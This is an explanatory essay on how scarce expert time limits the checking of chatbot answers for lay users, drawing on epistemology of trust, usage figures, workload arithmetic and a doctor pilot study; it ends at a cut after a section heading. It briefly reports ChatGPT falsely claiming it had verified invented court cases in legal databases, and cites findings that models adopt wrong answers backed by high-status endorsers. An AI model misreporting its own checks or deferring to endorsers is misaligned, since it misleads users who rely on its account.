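# Scarce expert attention as the limit on checking AI answers for lay users

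## Why do lay users need experts to check AI answers?

In an expert check, one qualified person examines one AI answer, or one claim in it, for a lay user and gives a verdict or a correction. A lay user is anyone who asks a question in a field where they cannot judge the answer on its merits, so a tax lawyer asking about a rash is a lay user. The answers come mostly from chatbots, which use large language models trained on enormous collections of text to produce fluent replies to whatever a person types. People ask chatbots about symptoms, leases, tax returns and failing boilers, in numbers that no profession could keep up with, and most of them are lay users.

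In a hypothetical case, a woman who takes a daily tablet for high blood pressure hurts her back and asks a chatbot whether she can add an over-the-counter painkiller. The chatbot replies that most adults can combine the two for a few days, explains why in two clear paragraphs, and links to a page on a hospital's website. Everything in the reply is true, but it omits that the combination can harm people whose kidneys already work poorly. The woman's kidneys work poorly, but she has no idea that this matters.

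She can check a good deal by herself:

- whether the linked page exists and a hospital really runs it;
- whether the page contains the statement that the chatbot attributes to it;
- whether the names and doses in the reply match those on her two boxes.

Other things are beyond her:

- whether the reply leaves out something important;
- whether a rule for most adults applies to her, with her kidneys and her other tablets;
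- whether the explanation, which she can follow, actually supports the conclusion.

All of her own checks can come out clean and the answer can still hurt her.

### Believing on someone else's evidence

It is ordinary for a lay user to rely on experts. Hardwig (1985) opened *Epistemic Dependence* by listing things he believed without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburetor needed rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short". Epistemic dependence means having good reason to believe something only because someone else has the evidence for it.

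In Hardwig's formula, person B has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe a proposition, *p*. B's reasons concern A (that A has done the necessary inquiry, say) and add nothing to the case for *p*. Hardwig gave two arguments for this. First, the case for *p* is no stronger after B finds out about A's evidence than before. Second, a chain of people who rely on one another has to end with somebody who holds the evidence, because nobody can establish a truth by investigating what other people believe about it. In the medicines case, *p* is "I can take these together", and the chain ends with the researchers who ran the trials and collected the reports of harm. A pharmacist who knows that work can pass on its results. When a chatbot takes the pharmacist's place, the woman needs some reason to think that this particular answer rests on the researchers' evidence.

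A layperson has not done the expert's inquiry and may be unable to do it, to weigh the expert's evidence, or even to understand that evidence. Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, though he expected many philosophers to resist this. A person who insisted on intellectual independence in everything would end up with crude and untested beliefs. He advised that a patient whose doctors disagree should not make her own diagnosis, even if she tries to "read up some" first. She can ask other experts to rank her doctors, but then she depends on those experts too.

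People accept this dependence because they know far more with it than without it. Hardwig's example was a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors on short-lived particles called charmed particles. The equipment took about 50 person-years to build, and the data took about 50 more to collect. The team then measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that counted, and the group that analyzed about a third of the data spent about 60 person-years on it. No single physicist could have done the work, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

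In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) showed that a community can benefit when some members pursue the less promising idea. He imagined chemists trying to find a molecule's structure with two methods, one better than the other. If each chemist reasons alone, all of them pick the better method, and if it fails, everyone fails. In one version of his model, a method with *n* workers succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the method's maximum probability of success and *k* measures how quickly adding workers brings it near that maximum. With *N* chemists, the best number to assign to the better method is (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/(2*k*), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the values of *p* for the better and worse methods.

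Suppose there are 20 chemists, *k* is 0.2, and the two methods' chances of success top out at 50 and 30 percent. If all 20 chemists use the better method, the community has a 49 percent chance of success. If 11 use it and 9 use the other, the chance is just under 70 percent. Kitcher assumed that the two methods never both succeed, to keep the algebra short. He also found that chemists who care only about winning a prize may divide themselves up rather well, since each member of a smaller group has better odds. With these numbers, they settle at 14 and 6, for a 68 percent chance. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) later reached a related result in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, using a different model in which a mix of mavericks and followers works best in many research domains.

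Kitcher was writing about how researchers should divide their effort and did not address lay trust. Hardwig's work connects the two subjects. Once the chemists have split up, each group has to largely trust the other's results, and everyone outside chemistry has to trust both groups.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence, tried on a chatbot

Hardwig later called this sort of trust blind. Goldman (2001) objected to the word in *Experts*, arguing that a lay person who lacks the expert's reasons may still have her own reasons for thinking that the expert's are good. In the hardest form of the problem he posed, a novice has to decide which of two supposed experts to believe when they contradict each other, without becoming an expert herself. A chatbot user is usually in a slightly different position, with only one adviser and no rival to compare it with.

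Scholars disagree about whether a chatbot can be an authority to defer to at all. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, holds that it cannot, because it models discourse but has no independent connection to the world the discourse is about. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply to a similar skeptic that AI can be a source of epistemic authority without being an expert. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) favors a definition from the philosopher Jäger that also lends support to this view. It defines authority relative to a person, as roughly a source that really is in a much better position than that person on the subject, and that the person rightly takes to be able and prepared to help. A good chatbot probably meets this standard for the woman with the bad back. Its training covered more pharmacology than she will ever learn, and Hardwig thought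 that even a lesser expert's opinion beats a layman's. So she may be reasonable to prefer its answer to her own guess. But she cannot tell its bad answers from its good ones, and Goldman's five kinds of evidence would have to help her do so.

Goldman divided the statements in an expert's argument into esoteric ones, which only people in the field can judge, and exoteric ones, which anyone can. Since most of the argument depends on the esoteric statements, he proposed that novices judge experts indirectly. If one expert keeps producing rebuttals and the other never answers them, the novice may infer that the first knows more. He also treated quick, smooth replies as weak evidence of expertise, but warned that a well-coached witness can produce them too. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects prepared debaters to look better than real experts who lack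 debating skill. Speed and polish are worthless as evidence with a chatbot, because it writes wrong answers just as quickly and as well as right ones. Lay users can still check the exoteric parts of its answers, the most useful of which are citations. Magnus describes two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were genuine, it replied that it had looked them up in legal databases, which it had no means of consulting. Many chatbots can now search, but a lay user should still open the cited page herself.

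What about a second opinion? Goldman's treatment of agreement is the most mathematical part of his paper. Write H for "the pair is safe", X for "the first adviser calls it safe" and Y for "the second adviser calls it safe". The strength of their joint testimony is

P(X | H)/P(X | not H) × P(Y | X, H)/P(Y | X, not H).

Suppose a chatbot calls a pair safe in 90 percent of the cases where it is safe and in 30 percent of the cases where it is not. Its "safe" then has a strength of three, which takes a user from even odds to 75 percent. If a second chatbot has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, its agreement raises the strength to nine and the user's confidence to 90 percent. But if the second chatbot agrees with the first 95 percent of the time, whether the first is right or wrong, its agreement multiplies the strength by 0.95/0.95, or one. The user stays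 at 75 percent however many such chatbots she asks.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes the principle that Goldman drew from this, that wholly dependent opinions add nothing, and holds that it is not true in general. The cancellation is plain arithmetic, though, so for chatbots the open matter is how closely their errors run together. They have learned from much of the same internet, which is a reason to expect a good deal of overlap. The user can make it worse by mentioning what somebody else has told her. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports that language models shift toward an answer in proportion to the apparent expertise of whoever endorses it. When a high-ranking endorser backs a wrong answer, the models adopt the error more often and become more confident in it. Models that reason at length before answering are about as susceptible. The leaflet in the packet makes a better second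 opinion, since its writers never saw the chatbot's reply. (If the chatbot was only echoing the leaflet, the leaflet is doing all the work.)

In Goldman's account, credentials are also a form of agreement. A degree or licence shows that people already in the field judged the candidate to have mastered its methods and basic facts. It also stays with the person who earned it, whereas a chatbot's test results can much more easily stop applying to the chatbot someone is using. Magnus points out that users can't judge one company's chatbot by a figure for another's, that engineers may retrain or adjust a chatbot between two visits, and that accuracy depends on the topic and even the wording of the question. *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) adds, following the sociologists Collins and Evans, that becoming an expert takes both individual accomplishment and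 recognition by others. A published evaluation is the closest a chatbot has to a licence, and it has some value if it names the version and covers questions like the user's. Without one, people tend to judge by the name. Saunders (2026), in *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?*, describes the same tendency in academic fields where nobody has the capacity to vet the work.

Interests are easier for an outsider to find out about. Goldman cited a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. A chatbot user can look up who owns the service and how the owner makes money, and can be more careful when the advice favors a product. But this is of little use to the woman in the example, because nobody stood to gain from leaving out her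 kidneys.

TheTRACK record is the remaining kind of evidence, and Goldman thought it might be the novice's best. A novice who cannot judge answers can still count some of the right ones, because a statement that only experts can judge now may be one that anyone can check later. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day can look up and see. In the same way, a car owner can see that the repaired car runs. Users can build up this kind of record for a chatbot wherever results show up quickly, as with a spreadsheet formula that works or doesn't. It is much harder with medicines. If a combination seriously harms one person in 200, then 199 of every 200 people who take it on bad advice will notice nothing and will think better of the adviser. A meaningful record would need many answers graded by people who know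 the subject, and so would an evaluation that could stand in for a licence. Experts therefore have to produce the two kinds of evidence that would help the novice most.

### How far indirect signs can take her

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, makes a strong case for being more hopeful about lay people. She asked what someone with a high-school education and a web browser can find out about the people who make scientific claims. Her tests cover expertise (ranked from lay people up to the leaders of a field), honesty, and willingness to answer critics. A lay person then looks for a consensus among those who pass, and suspends judgment if there is none. Anderson tried this on climate change, using only the first few results of a simple Google search and the prominent links from them. She didn't need to understand a climate model to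 do it. Starting from Wikipedia, she found a review of the scientific literature in which 75 percent of the papers endorsed or took for granted that humans are changing the climate and none rejected it. She also found a survey in which 97 percent of actively publishing climatologists agreed that human activity contributes significantly.

The same method would help the woman with two medicines up to a point. She could find out which bodies publish guidance on drug interactions, see that pharmacists use it, and notice whether the sources agree. But the method has two problems when the adviser is a chatbot. First, a lay person applying Anderson's test of answering critics looks at the form of a reply, because she cannot judge its content. In Anderson's example, a man who denies evolution hears about a series of fossils that leads to modern whales, and fails the test because he simply repeats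 that no such fossils exist. He would have passed if he had objected that two of the fossils are reptiles, although that is false. Chatbots are very good at giving replies in the right form, so they can pass the test with false answers. Second, Anderson's method finds the consensus on a public question, but the woman's question is partly about her own kidneys, which no literature covers.

Anderson herself saw a gap between what people can do and what they do. In 2010 only half of Americans believed that human activity had caused global warming, down from 61 percent in 2007, and she traced this to misleading media, to political segregation and to people's habit of trusting experts who share their values. Levy's objection goes deeper. He grants that people use criteria like Goldman's and Anderson's, but says that they use them to extend trust they already have, so the criteria fail those who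 trust the wrong sources to begin with. A question about a painkiller stirs fewer loyalties than one about the climate, and most people start from a reasonable trust in their pharmacy. For them the indirect signs work, and they lead to the counter, where somebody qualified can ask about kidneys. (Judging a stranger who sells checks online is harder.)

### What the expert checks

An expert can check an AI answer in several ways. The pharmacist might check a single claim, such as that the hospital's page supports short-term use by most adults. This is fairly quick, and the result applies to every other reply that contains the claim. But it would have missed the danger, which came from something the answer left out.

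Checking the whole answer means asking what is missing and whether the advice fits this person. The pharmacist needs facts that aren't in the chatbot's reply, such as the woman's age, blood tests and other tablets. This is the check that catches the kidney problem. It takes longer, and much of what the pharmacist concludes applies only to her.

Experts can also check the system that produces the answers. Suppose a panel of pharmacists grades 500 of the chatbot's replies about medicines, picked at random, and finds 15 wrong. That result is useful to everyone who asks such questions, and the company knows what to fix. The woman learns that about 3 percent of the chatbot's replies about medicines are wrong, but she still does not know whether the one she received is.

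Two measures describe how far any such effort reaches. Throughput is the number of checks an expert or group of experts completes per hour. Coverage is the share of all answers given to users that any expert has checked. If a pharmacist needs ten minutes to check a whole answer, throughput is six an hour, or 36 in a day with six hours of checking. If the chatbot gives 10,000 answers about medicines that day, a made-up and modest figure, coverage is 0.36 percent, and checking every answer would take 278 pharmacists who did nothing else. Halving the time per check would raise coverage to 0.72 percent.

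With so few checkers, the limit could be the hours that experts have or the minutes that each check takes. But a check may also fail to improve the answer or go to an answer that was already fine, and a good correction may never reach the next person who asks the same question. More pharmacists would ease the shortage of hours but do little about the other problems.

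## How many answers can experts check, and why is checking slow?

The best counts of demand concern health, and most of them come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that in January 2026 more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about healthcare. Over 5 percent of all messages, or billions a week, were about healthcare, and one in four of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million regular users asked about it at least once a week. The 40 million live all over the world, though Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care*, the first news report of these figures, described them as Americans until it was corrected.

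OpenAI has an interest in reporting large numbers, and the same document asks regulators for a clearer route to market for AI medical devices. Its count also includes questions that no doctor would need to see, such as how to compare insurance plans. But researchers outside the company also found that health is a major use. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 people in the United States shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. A language model assigned each of 3.4 million conversations a main subject from a list of 28, and health was the most common, at 10.2 percent. In a broader count that includes emotional support, the share was 22 percent. These shares aren't directly comparable to OpenAI's 5 percent, since one conversation can hold many messages and the participants were American volunteers.

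Users asked a question in four out of five of the health conversations, and asked ChatGPT to write or produce something in only 6 percent. Experts other than doctors would also have answers to check. Another 7.8 percent of conversations involved politics, government or law, and in just over half of those, or about 4 percent of all conversations, people asked about their own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation.

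The Rutgers researchers also looked at whether people check what ChatGPT tells them about politics. Users asked for evidence in 0.22 percent of political conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36 percent. In four out of five disputes over an answer, they simply asserted a view they already held. People may well check answers about their own medication more carefully. Still, it would be unwise to rely on lay users to do even the checks they can do, such as opening the linked page.

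Demand has grown since January. By July more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health, according to an OpenAI figure reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026). In early November Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, told the newsletter Big Technology that ChatGPT had reached 1.2 billion weekly users (IT之家, *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据*, 2026). It had added the last 200 million in two months. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes Fry's estimate that ChatGPT now handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google. Each user also asks for more over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people in a sample of new accounts sent 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up.

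OpenAI counted 40 million people asking ChatGPT about health each day. If that number has grown as fast as the number of weekly users, it is now around 60 million, but 40 million is safer to calculate with because it isn't an extrapolation. Neither figure includes people who ask other chatbots.

### What it would take to check everyone once

If experts checked one claim a day for each of the 40 million people, at 2.4 minutes a claim, the work would take 1.6 million hours a day (40,000,000 × 2.4 ÷ 60). That pace, 25 claims an hour, is fast even for checking a single sentence. An expert who checks for six hours a day gets through 150 claims, so the job would need about 267,000 experts, or 373,000 if each takes two days off a week.

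One claim is seldom the whole of an answer. A reply of a few paragraphs about a painkiller and a blood pressure tablet might state:

- what type of drug each one is;
- the usual dose, the daily maximum and the number of days;
- how one drug affects the other;
- which groups of people should avoid the combination;
- which symptoms should send the user to a doctor;
- what the hospital's page says about all this.

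An answer can easily reach 15 claims that way. At 2.4 minutes per claim, checking it takes 36 minutes, so an expert can check ten answers a day. Checking one answer a day for each of the 40 million askers would take 24 million hours a day and require 4 million experts.

If *N* is the number of answers a day, *m* the number of claims in each, *t* the minutes needed to check each claim and *h* the hours one person spends checking each day, then checking them all takes *Nmt*/(60*h*) people. The table gives this number for 40 million answers and a six-hour day. The ten-minute row is the pharmacist's check from the earlier example. Fifteen minutes is about the least time that doctors in a pilot study, described later, needed to write a report for a patient with a chronic disease.

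| What the expert does for each asker | Minutes | Answers per expert per day | Hours of work per day | Experts needed | Experts needed with two days off a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks one claim | 2.4 | 150 | 1.6 million | 267,000 | 373,000 |
| Checks a short answer as a whole | 10 | 36 | 6.7 million | 1.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Spends as long as a doctor writing a report | 15 | 24 | 10 million | 1.7 million | 2.3 million |
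| Checks 15 claims one by one | 36 | 10 | 24 million | 4 million | 5.6 million |

The world has roughly 13 million doctors. Checking one claim for each person who asks would occupy 2 percent of them. Checking fifteen would occupy nearly a third, or over two-fifths if they took weekends off, and those doctors would have no time to see patients.

The 36-minute figure might be too high, because several claims often rest on the same source, which makes the later ones quicker to check, and some claims don't affect what the person does next. It might also be too low, because it includes no time for noticing what the answer left out. It also covers only one answer per person per day. "Billions" of health messages a week means at least 2 billion, or about 286 million a day, which is about seven for each of the 40 million people. Plenty of those will be follow-ups or thanks, but checking one reply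 per person per day would still leave most replies unread.

The Rutgers figures allow a rough estimate from the other direction. The 65,689 adults behind the published results had about 52 conversations each over the year, about five of them mainly about health. At ten minutes per health conversation, a town made up of these people would need 57,800 hours of checking a year. A full-time checker who works six hours a day for 220 days supplies 1,320 hours, so the town would need 44 checkers, or 94 on the broader definition of health. People who volunteer their ChatGPT history for research may use it more than other people do, but a town of this size would find it hard to spare even half that number of pharmacists.

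Experts can check an answer in time only if they know the subject, read the language and are available when the question is asked. In the United States, seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside the hours of 8am to 5pm, according to OpenAI. A pharmacist who reads the painkiller answer the next morning may be too late, because the woman may have taken the tablet at midnight. Language limits the pool of checkers further, since more than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly write in a language other than English. A cardiologist in Ohio with a free afternoon is little help with a question in Burmese about a child's fever. Relative to where they started, user numbers have grown fastest in Africa and Asia and in poorer countries generally, many of which have few doctors per person.

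More realistically, a company might hire a fixed number of experts. If it hired 10,000 doctors to do nothing but check, they could verify one claim for 3.75 percent of the askers, or 15 claims for one asker in 400. The company would also have to keep hiring as its users increased. In January there was one daily health asker for every 20 weekly users. At that ratio, the 200 million users ChatGPT gained in two months brought 10 million more askers a day, and checking 15 claims for each would take another million experts.

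With 100,000 full-time experts, each asker would get 54 seconds of expert time. A specialist can sometimes spot a bad answer faster than that, but confirming that an answer is sound in that time is much harder, mostly for reasons other than reading speed.

### Why checking doesn't speed up with answering

A chatbot produces an explanation in moments, but someone may have to read the original sources, question the assumptions or ask a colleague to find out whether it is right. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, call this mismatch temporal asymmetry. They point out that checking takes time even when the answer is correct. They are writing about scientists who work with AI, and they argue from cases without measuring how long checking takes, but much of their reasoning also applies to checking answers for lay users.

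They also warn against using an answer's length to guess how long checking will take. A short reply can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while an expert may get through a long summary of familiar material quickly. "Yes, you can take these together" is six words long, but a pharmacist still needs the woman's medical details to confirm it. The same pharmacist could check three paragraphs on how blood pressure tablets work in a minute. So if a company shortened its chatbot's answers, its reviewers would have less to read but might not finish checking much sooner.

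Citations save only some of the time a check takes, because somebody still has to read the cited page. If the hospital's page runs to 1,200 words and the pharmacist reads 240 words a minute, that one link takes five minutes to read, twice the time allowed for a claim. She can search the page for the right paragraph, but then she may miss the warning two paragraphs below it. Without the link she would have to find a source herself, which is usually slower, and she might not check the claim at all.

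How long checking takes depends heavily on the checker's expertise. According to Celik and Al-Hashimi, a claim that an expert can assess in minutes may take a novice days, and a researcher from another field may not be able to assess it at all. Recruiting whichever professionals are free therefore wouldn't reduce the totals in the table. On a question about kidneys and blood pressure tablets, a dentist's knowledge is closer to a lay user's than to a pharmacist's, so a dentist would need much longer than ten minutes.

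Celik and Al-Hashimi mainly worry about what happens when people put off checking. They use "verification debt" to mean the checking that still has to happen before anyone can rely on a claim. An unchecked idea does no harm while everybody treats it as unchecked, but the debt begins when someone builds on it. This can happen within a minute in a chatbot conversation. The woman with the bad back asks whether she can combine the two medicines, then how much of the painkiller to take, then whether she can go on for a second week. The second and third answers assume that the first was right. A pharmacist who sees only the third has to go back to the first and, if it is wrong, redo everything that depends on it.

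Their remedy is a shared map of claims, sources and assumptions that records who has checked what. It also has "decision gates", where work stops until someone has checked the claims it depends on or knowingly accepted the risk. For the woman, the gate is the point at which she would swallow the tablet. Perhaps three of the 15 claims matter for that decision, and checking only those would cut the time from 36 minutes to about seven. But an expert has to choose the three, and the claim that matters most may not be among the 15.

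Omissions are slow to check because there is no sentence to examine. The pharmacist can compare a wrong dose with a reference book. But to notice that a reply fails to mention kidneys, she has to think through what a good reply would contain, which is close to answering the question herself. The chatbot's draft gives her little help and can even distract her, because it seems complete.

The pharmacist then needs facts about the user. At a pharmacy counter, she would ask about the user's kidneys and hear the answer in a few seconds. When she checks a chatbot's reply remotely, she sends a question and moves on to another case. If the user replies, which some never will, she has to remind herself of the first case. She can work during the wait, but switching between cases takes up some of her working time.

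A chatbot can do better here if the user tells it more. OpenAI describes a Seattle man with a rare clotting disease who gave ChatGPT a list of his medications and the over-the-counter products he planned to take. ChatGPT flagged risks to his kidneys, which is the warning that the woman in the example missed. Companies choose which success stories to publish, so this one shows only that a chatbot can catch such risks. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature that lets users in the United States connect their medical records, which should make such warnings more common. But the feature may not shorten the expert's check. An answer that draws on ten years of records is probably better, but anyone who checks it properly has to look at those records too.

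Users can quickly test some answers themselves. OpenAI also describes a woman in San Francisco whose mother, in Indonesia, had suddenly lost some of her vision. ChatGPT warned that the cause could be dangerously high blood pressure. The mother took a few minutes to measure her blood pressure with a home monitor, found that it was high, and went to hospital. Answers that a user can test this easily need much less of an expert's time, at least when the test supports the answer. A normal reading would have left the sudden loss of vision unexplained, and she would still have needed a doctor.

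### Knowing when to stop

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, studies how people work with automated decision aids. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), she points out that people who create something usually know when it is finished, or at least good enough. A checker doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what form it would take, so it is much less obvious when to stop.

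Suppose, for illustration, that one answer in ten contains a serious error and that a careful ten-minute reading catches half of the errors. An answer that comes through one reading clean still has a 5.3 percent chance of being seriously wrong. After a second clean reading the chance is 2.7 percent, and after a third it is 1.4 percent, so each reading removes about half as much risk as the one before. No number of readings brings the risk to zero, so the pharmacist stops when the remaining risk seems too small to justify another ten minutes. That point could reasonably come later for a drug that can damage kidneys than for a cold remedy. This calculation also overstates how much rereading helps, because it treats each reading as a fresh chance to notice an error, and in practice a person who has missed something once tends to miss it again.

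Better chatbots make this harder in one respect. Feigh compares the checker's task to airport security, where inspectors miss unusual threats more often than common ones because it is easy to conclude that a rare threat isn't there. Take the pharmacist who checks 36 answers a day. If 3 percent of the answers are wrong, she meets about one bad answer a day. If the chatbot improves until 0.3 percent are wrong, she meets one about every nine working days, and has to read more than 300 good answers with full attention in between. Users are much better off with the second chatbot. But the pharmacist has a duller job, and each error she does catch costs 56 hours of checking instead of six. (That is if she catches every one. Feigh notes that people can gradually become less vigilant when an automated system usually performs well, and that checking which finds nothing wrong can feel like wasted effort.)

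After finding an error, the expert has to correct it and recheck whatever the correction affects. If the pharmacist changes "most adults can combine these for a few days" to "not with poor kidneys", the explanation beneath it may no longer fit. The woman also needs advice on what to take instead, and that new answer has its own claims to check. Feigh cites research on AI suggestions in which people were less likely to fix mistakes they had found if the fixes took more work.

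Checking an answer isn't necessarily easier than writing one. Feigh cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies which found that people remember what they have produced far better than what they have only read. She adds that text which is easy to read also seems more credible, and chatbots write text that is very easy to read. An expert checking a draft still has to look up the dose and think about the patient, as they would have done while writing the answer themselves, and must also resist accepting the draft because it sounds right.

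How much checking slows work in practice is less certain. Feigh mentions a randomized trial in which experienced software developers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. They used tools from early 2025, and coding tools are far better now. Other studies she cites found gains in office work. She says the evidence doesn't establish a universal "tax" on checking, only that drafting speed is an incomplete measure of productivity.

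### Good drafts that saved no time

A small medical pilot comes closer to the kind of check lay users would need. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, built a tool to help doctors write reports for patients with long-term conditions on how well the patients were keeping to their treatment. Doctors typically need 15 minutes or more to write such a report by hand. In the pilot, Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, drafted the report from the patient's medication list, readings from home devices and a short dialogue. Each part of the draft covered what had happened, why it mattered and what to do next.

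The designers tried to make the doctor's part quick. They put everything on one page, with charts beside the sentences they supported, and let the doctor edit sentences in place. The tool marked each case as urgent, needing attention or stable. A missed critical task, such as a daily blood pressure reading, made the case urgent whatever else the data showed. The model could not send anything itself, so every report went through a doctor.

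Three doctors reviewed 24 draft reports, 14 of them on urgent cases, and scored each on 12 questions from 1 to 10, where 5 meant "as good as what I do now by hand". The average was 4.86, so they rated the drafts about as good as their own work. They changed an estimated 8.3 percent of the text. They found one minor safety concern, which they corrected, and no critical ones.

The average score for time and effort saved was 4.79, where 5 again meant equal to manual work. The difference from 5 was not statistically significant. One doctor rated the tool exactly equal to writing by hand, one found it clearly worse, and one leaned toward finding it better.

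Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox". The doctors remained responsible for every word that reached the patient, so they verified every word, however good the draft was. The amount of editing fits this explanation, because a doctor who will change 8 percent of a report doesn't know in advance which 8 percent and has to read all of it against the charts. Better drafts reduce the editing, which was already a small part of the job.

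The evidence is thin, though. Nobody timed the doctors, so "no time saved" is their impression on a questionnaire. If all 24 scores count as independent, the average of 4.79 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 4.4 to 5.1, which makes a noticeable saving unlikely. But the scores came from only three people, who clearly disagreed with one another, so the true uncertainty is larger. Most of the cases were urgent, and a doctor might skim a report on a stable patient. The tool was also new to the doctors. The pilot didn't test whether they read every line because they were responsible for the result, and doctors with no liability might have done the same because they cared about the patient.

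The explanation is still plausible, given the rules on liability and insurance. Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that doctors keep full liability when they use AI tools and that malpractice insurance often excludes incidents involving AI. Feigh traces the general problem to the engineer David Woods, who in 1985 described a double bind in which the automation has the practical authority and the human keeps the responsibility. A pharmacist who approves a chatbot's answer for a stranger faces a more severe version of this problem, because she may have only the conversation to go on, while the doctors in the pilot had the patient's readings. Her name is still on the approval if the stranger comes to harm.

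Zhang and colleagues want two changes that would loosen this constraint. The first is tools that let doctors approve a report section by section, or concentrate on the parts where the model's confidence is lowest. The second is legal and financial, since doctors will skip a paragraph more readily if the law and their insurer treat skipping it as reasonable. The tools alone would probably change little, because a doctor who is liable for the whole report has good reason to read even the paragraphs that the software marked as safe.

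### When experts are swamped

Some experts already receive more AI-assisted material than they can read. Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, has welcomed reports of errors in his books for more than fifty years. In *Moratorium*, a notice on his website, he explains that language models have made his readers so productive that reports now arrive much faster than he can read them. He insists on verifying everything himself because he wants to take personal responsibility for getting it right. He writes that this "takes time" and that he has "less than zero" available.

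Knuth will not look at any error report sent after November 25, 2026, until he has posted an updated list of known errors for the book it concerns. He had sampled the recent reports at random and found that the vast majority described errors other people had already sent in.

Stopping can make more sense than working a little faster. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 reports arrive each day and Knuth can deal with 20. The pile grows by 30 a day and reaches 900 after a month, which is 45 days' work even if no more arrive. If he works 10 percent faster, he deals with 22 a day and the pile still grows by 28. But if 80 percent of the reports are repeats and he can keep those from reaching him, only ten arrive each day and he has time to spare. An updated list could do that without Knuth working faster or lowering his standard, because readers or their chatbots could look up an error before reporting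 it.

Mathematicians have had the same problem on a larger scale. Celik and Al-Hashimi recount that mathematicians were still working through OpenAI's long manuscript on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, when the company released more than 700 others. These covered 372 families of problems and were at different stages of verification, and OpenAI later revised or withdrew some of them. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, but not advice about painkillers. Even with a formal proof, a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and work out what the result adds.

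Both cases concern material that people send to experts, and lay questions differ from it in two ways. Knuth's readers all study the same few books, so they keep finding the same mistakes. Health questions surely repeat a good deal too, but kidney function and other medications vary from person to person, so a list of known errors would settle fewer of them. Knuth can also leave reports until he has time to read them, whereas the woman with the bad back gets her chatbot's answer within seconds even if no expert is free to check it. When that happens, no backlog builds up and no notice appears on a website.

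## Does an expert's check make the answer better?

Even an expert with enough time may not improve an answer. She may correct a mistake, but she may also miss it or change something that was right. Whether checking improves answers overall depends on how often each of these happens and how good the answers were to begin with.

Let *e* be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong before anyone checks them. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects or stops. The false-correction rate, *s*, is the share of right answers that she makes wrong or wrongly rejects. The wrong answers that remain after her review are the ones she missed plus the ones she spoiled:

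error after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*

This is lower than *e* only if she fixes more answers than she spoils, which means *ec* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*s*. She fixes as many as she spoils when *e* equals *s*/(*s* + *c*).

Suppose a pharmacist catches 60 percent of wrong answers and turns 3 percent of right ones wrong. The table shows the results of her reviewing 10,000 answers.

| AI's error rate | Wrong before review | Fixed | Spoiled | Wrong after review | Error rate after review |
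|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 240 | 1,040 | 10.4% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 270 | 670 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 285 | 485 | 4.85% |
| 2% | 200 | 120 | 294 | 374 | 3.74% |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 297 | 337 | 3.37% |

The expert's review is very useful when the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time. When it is wrong 5 percent of the time, her 10,000 checks leave only 15 fewer wrong answers. At ten minutes a check, that is 111 hours of work for each error removed. The break-even point is close to 4.8 percent, and below that her review adds more errors than it removes. If the AI is wrong 2 percent of the time, her review nearly doubles the number of errors. If the AI were never wrong, her review would make 3 percent of the answers wrong.

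With a good AI, spoiling fewer right answers helps more than catching more wrong ones. If the pharmacist caught 90 percent of wrong answers instead of 60 percent, the break-even point would fall only to 3.2 percent. If she still caught 60 percent but spoiled only one right answer in 200, it would fall to 0.8 percent.

The formula counts all errors equally, though some do more harm than others. A missed error could damage the kidneys of the woman with the bad back, while a false correction might only lead a healthy person to buy a different painkiller. Some false corrections are dangerous too, such as telling someone to stop taking a tablet they need. At an AI error rate of 2 percent, the pharmacist's review is still worth having if the errors she fixes are, on average, about two and a half times as harmful as the ones she adds.

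### Doctors reviewing an AI's drafts

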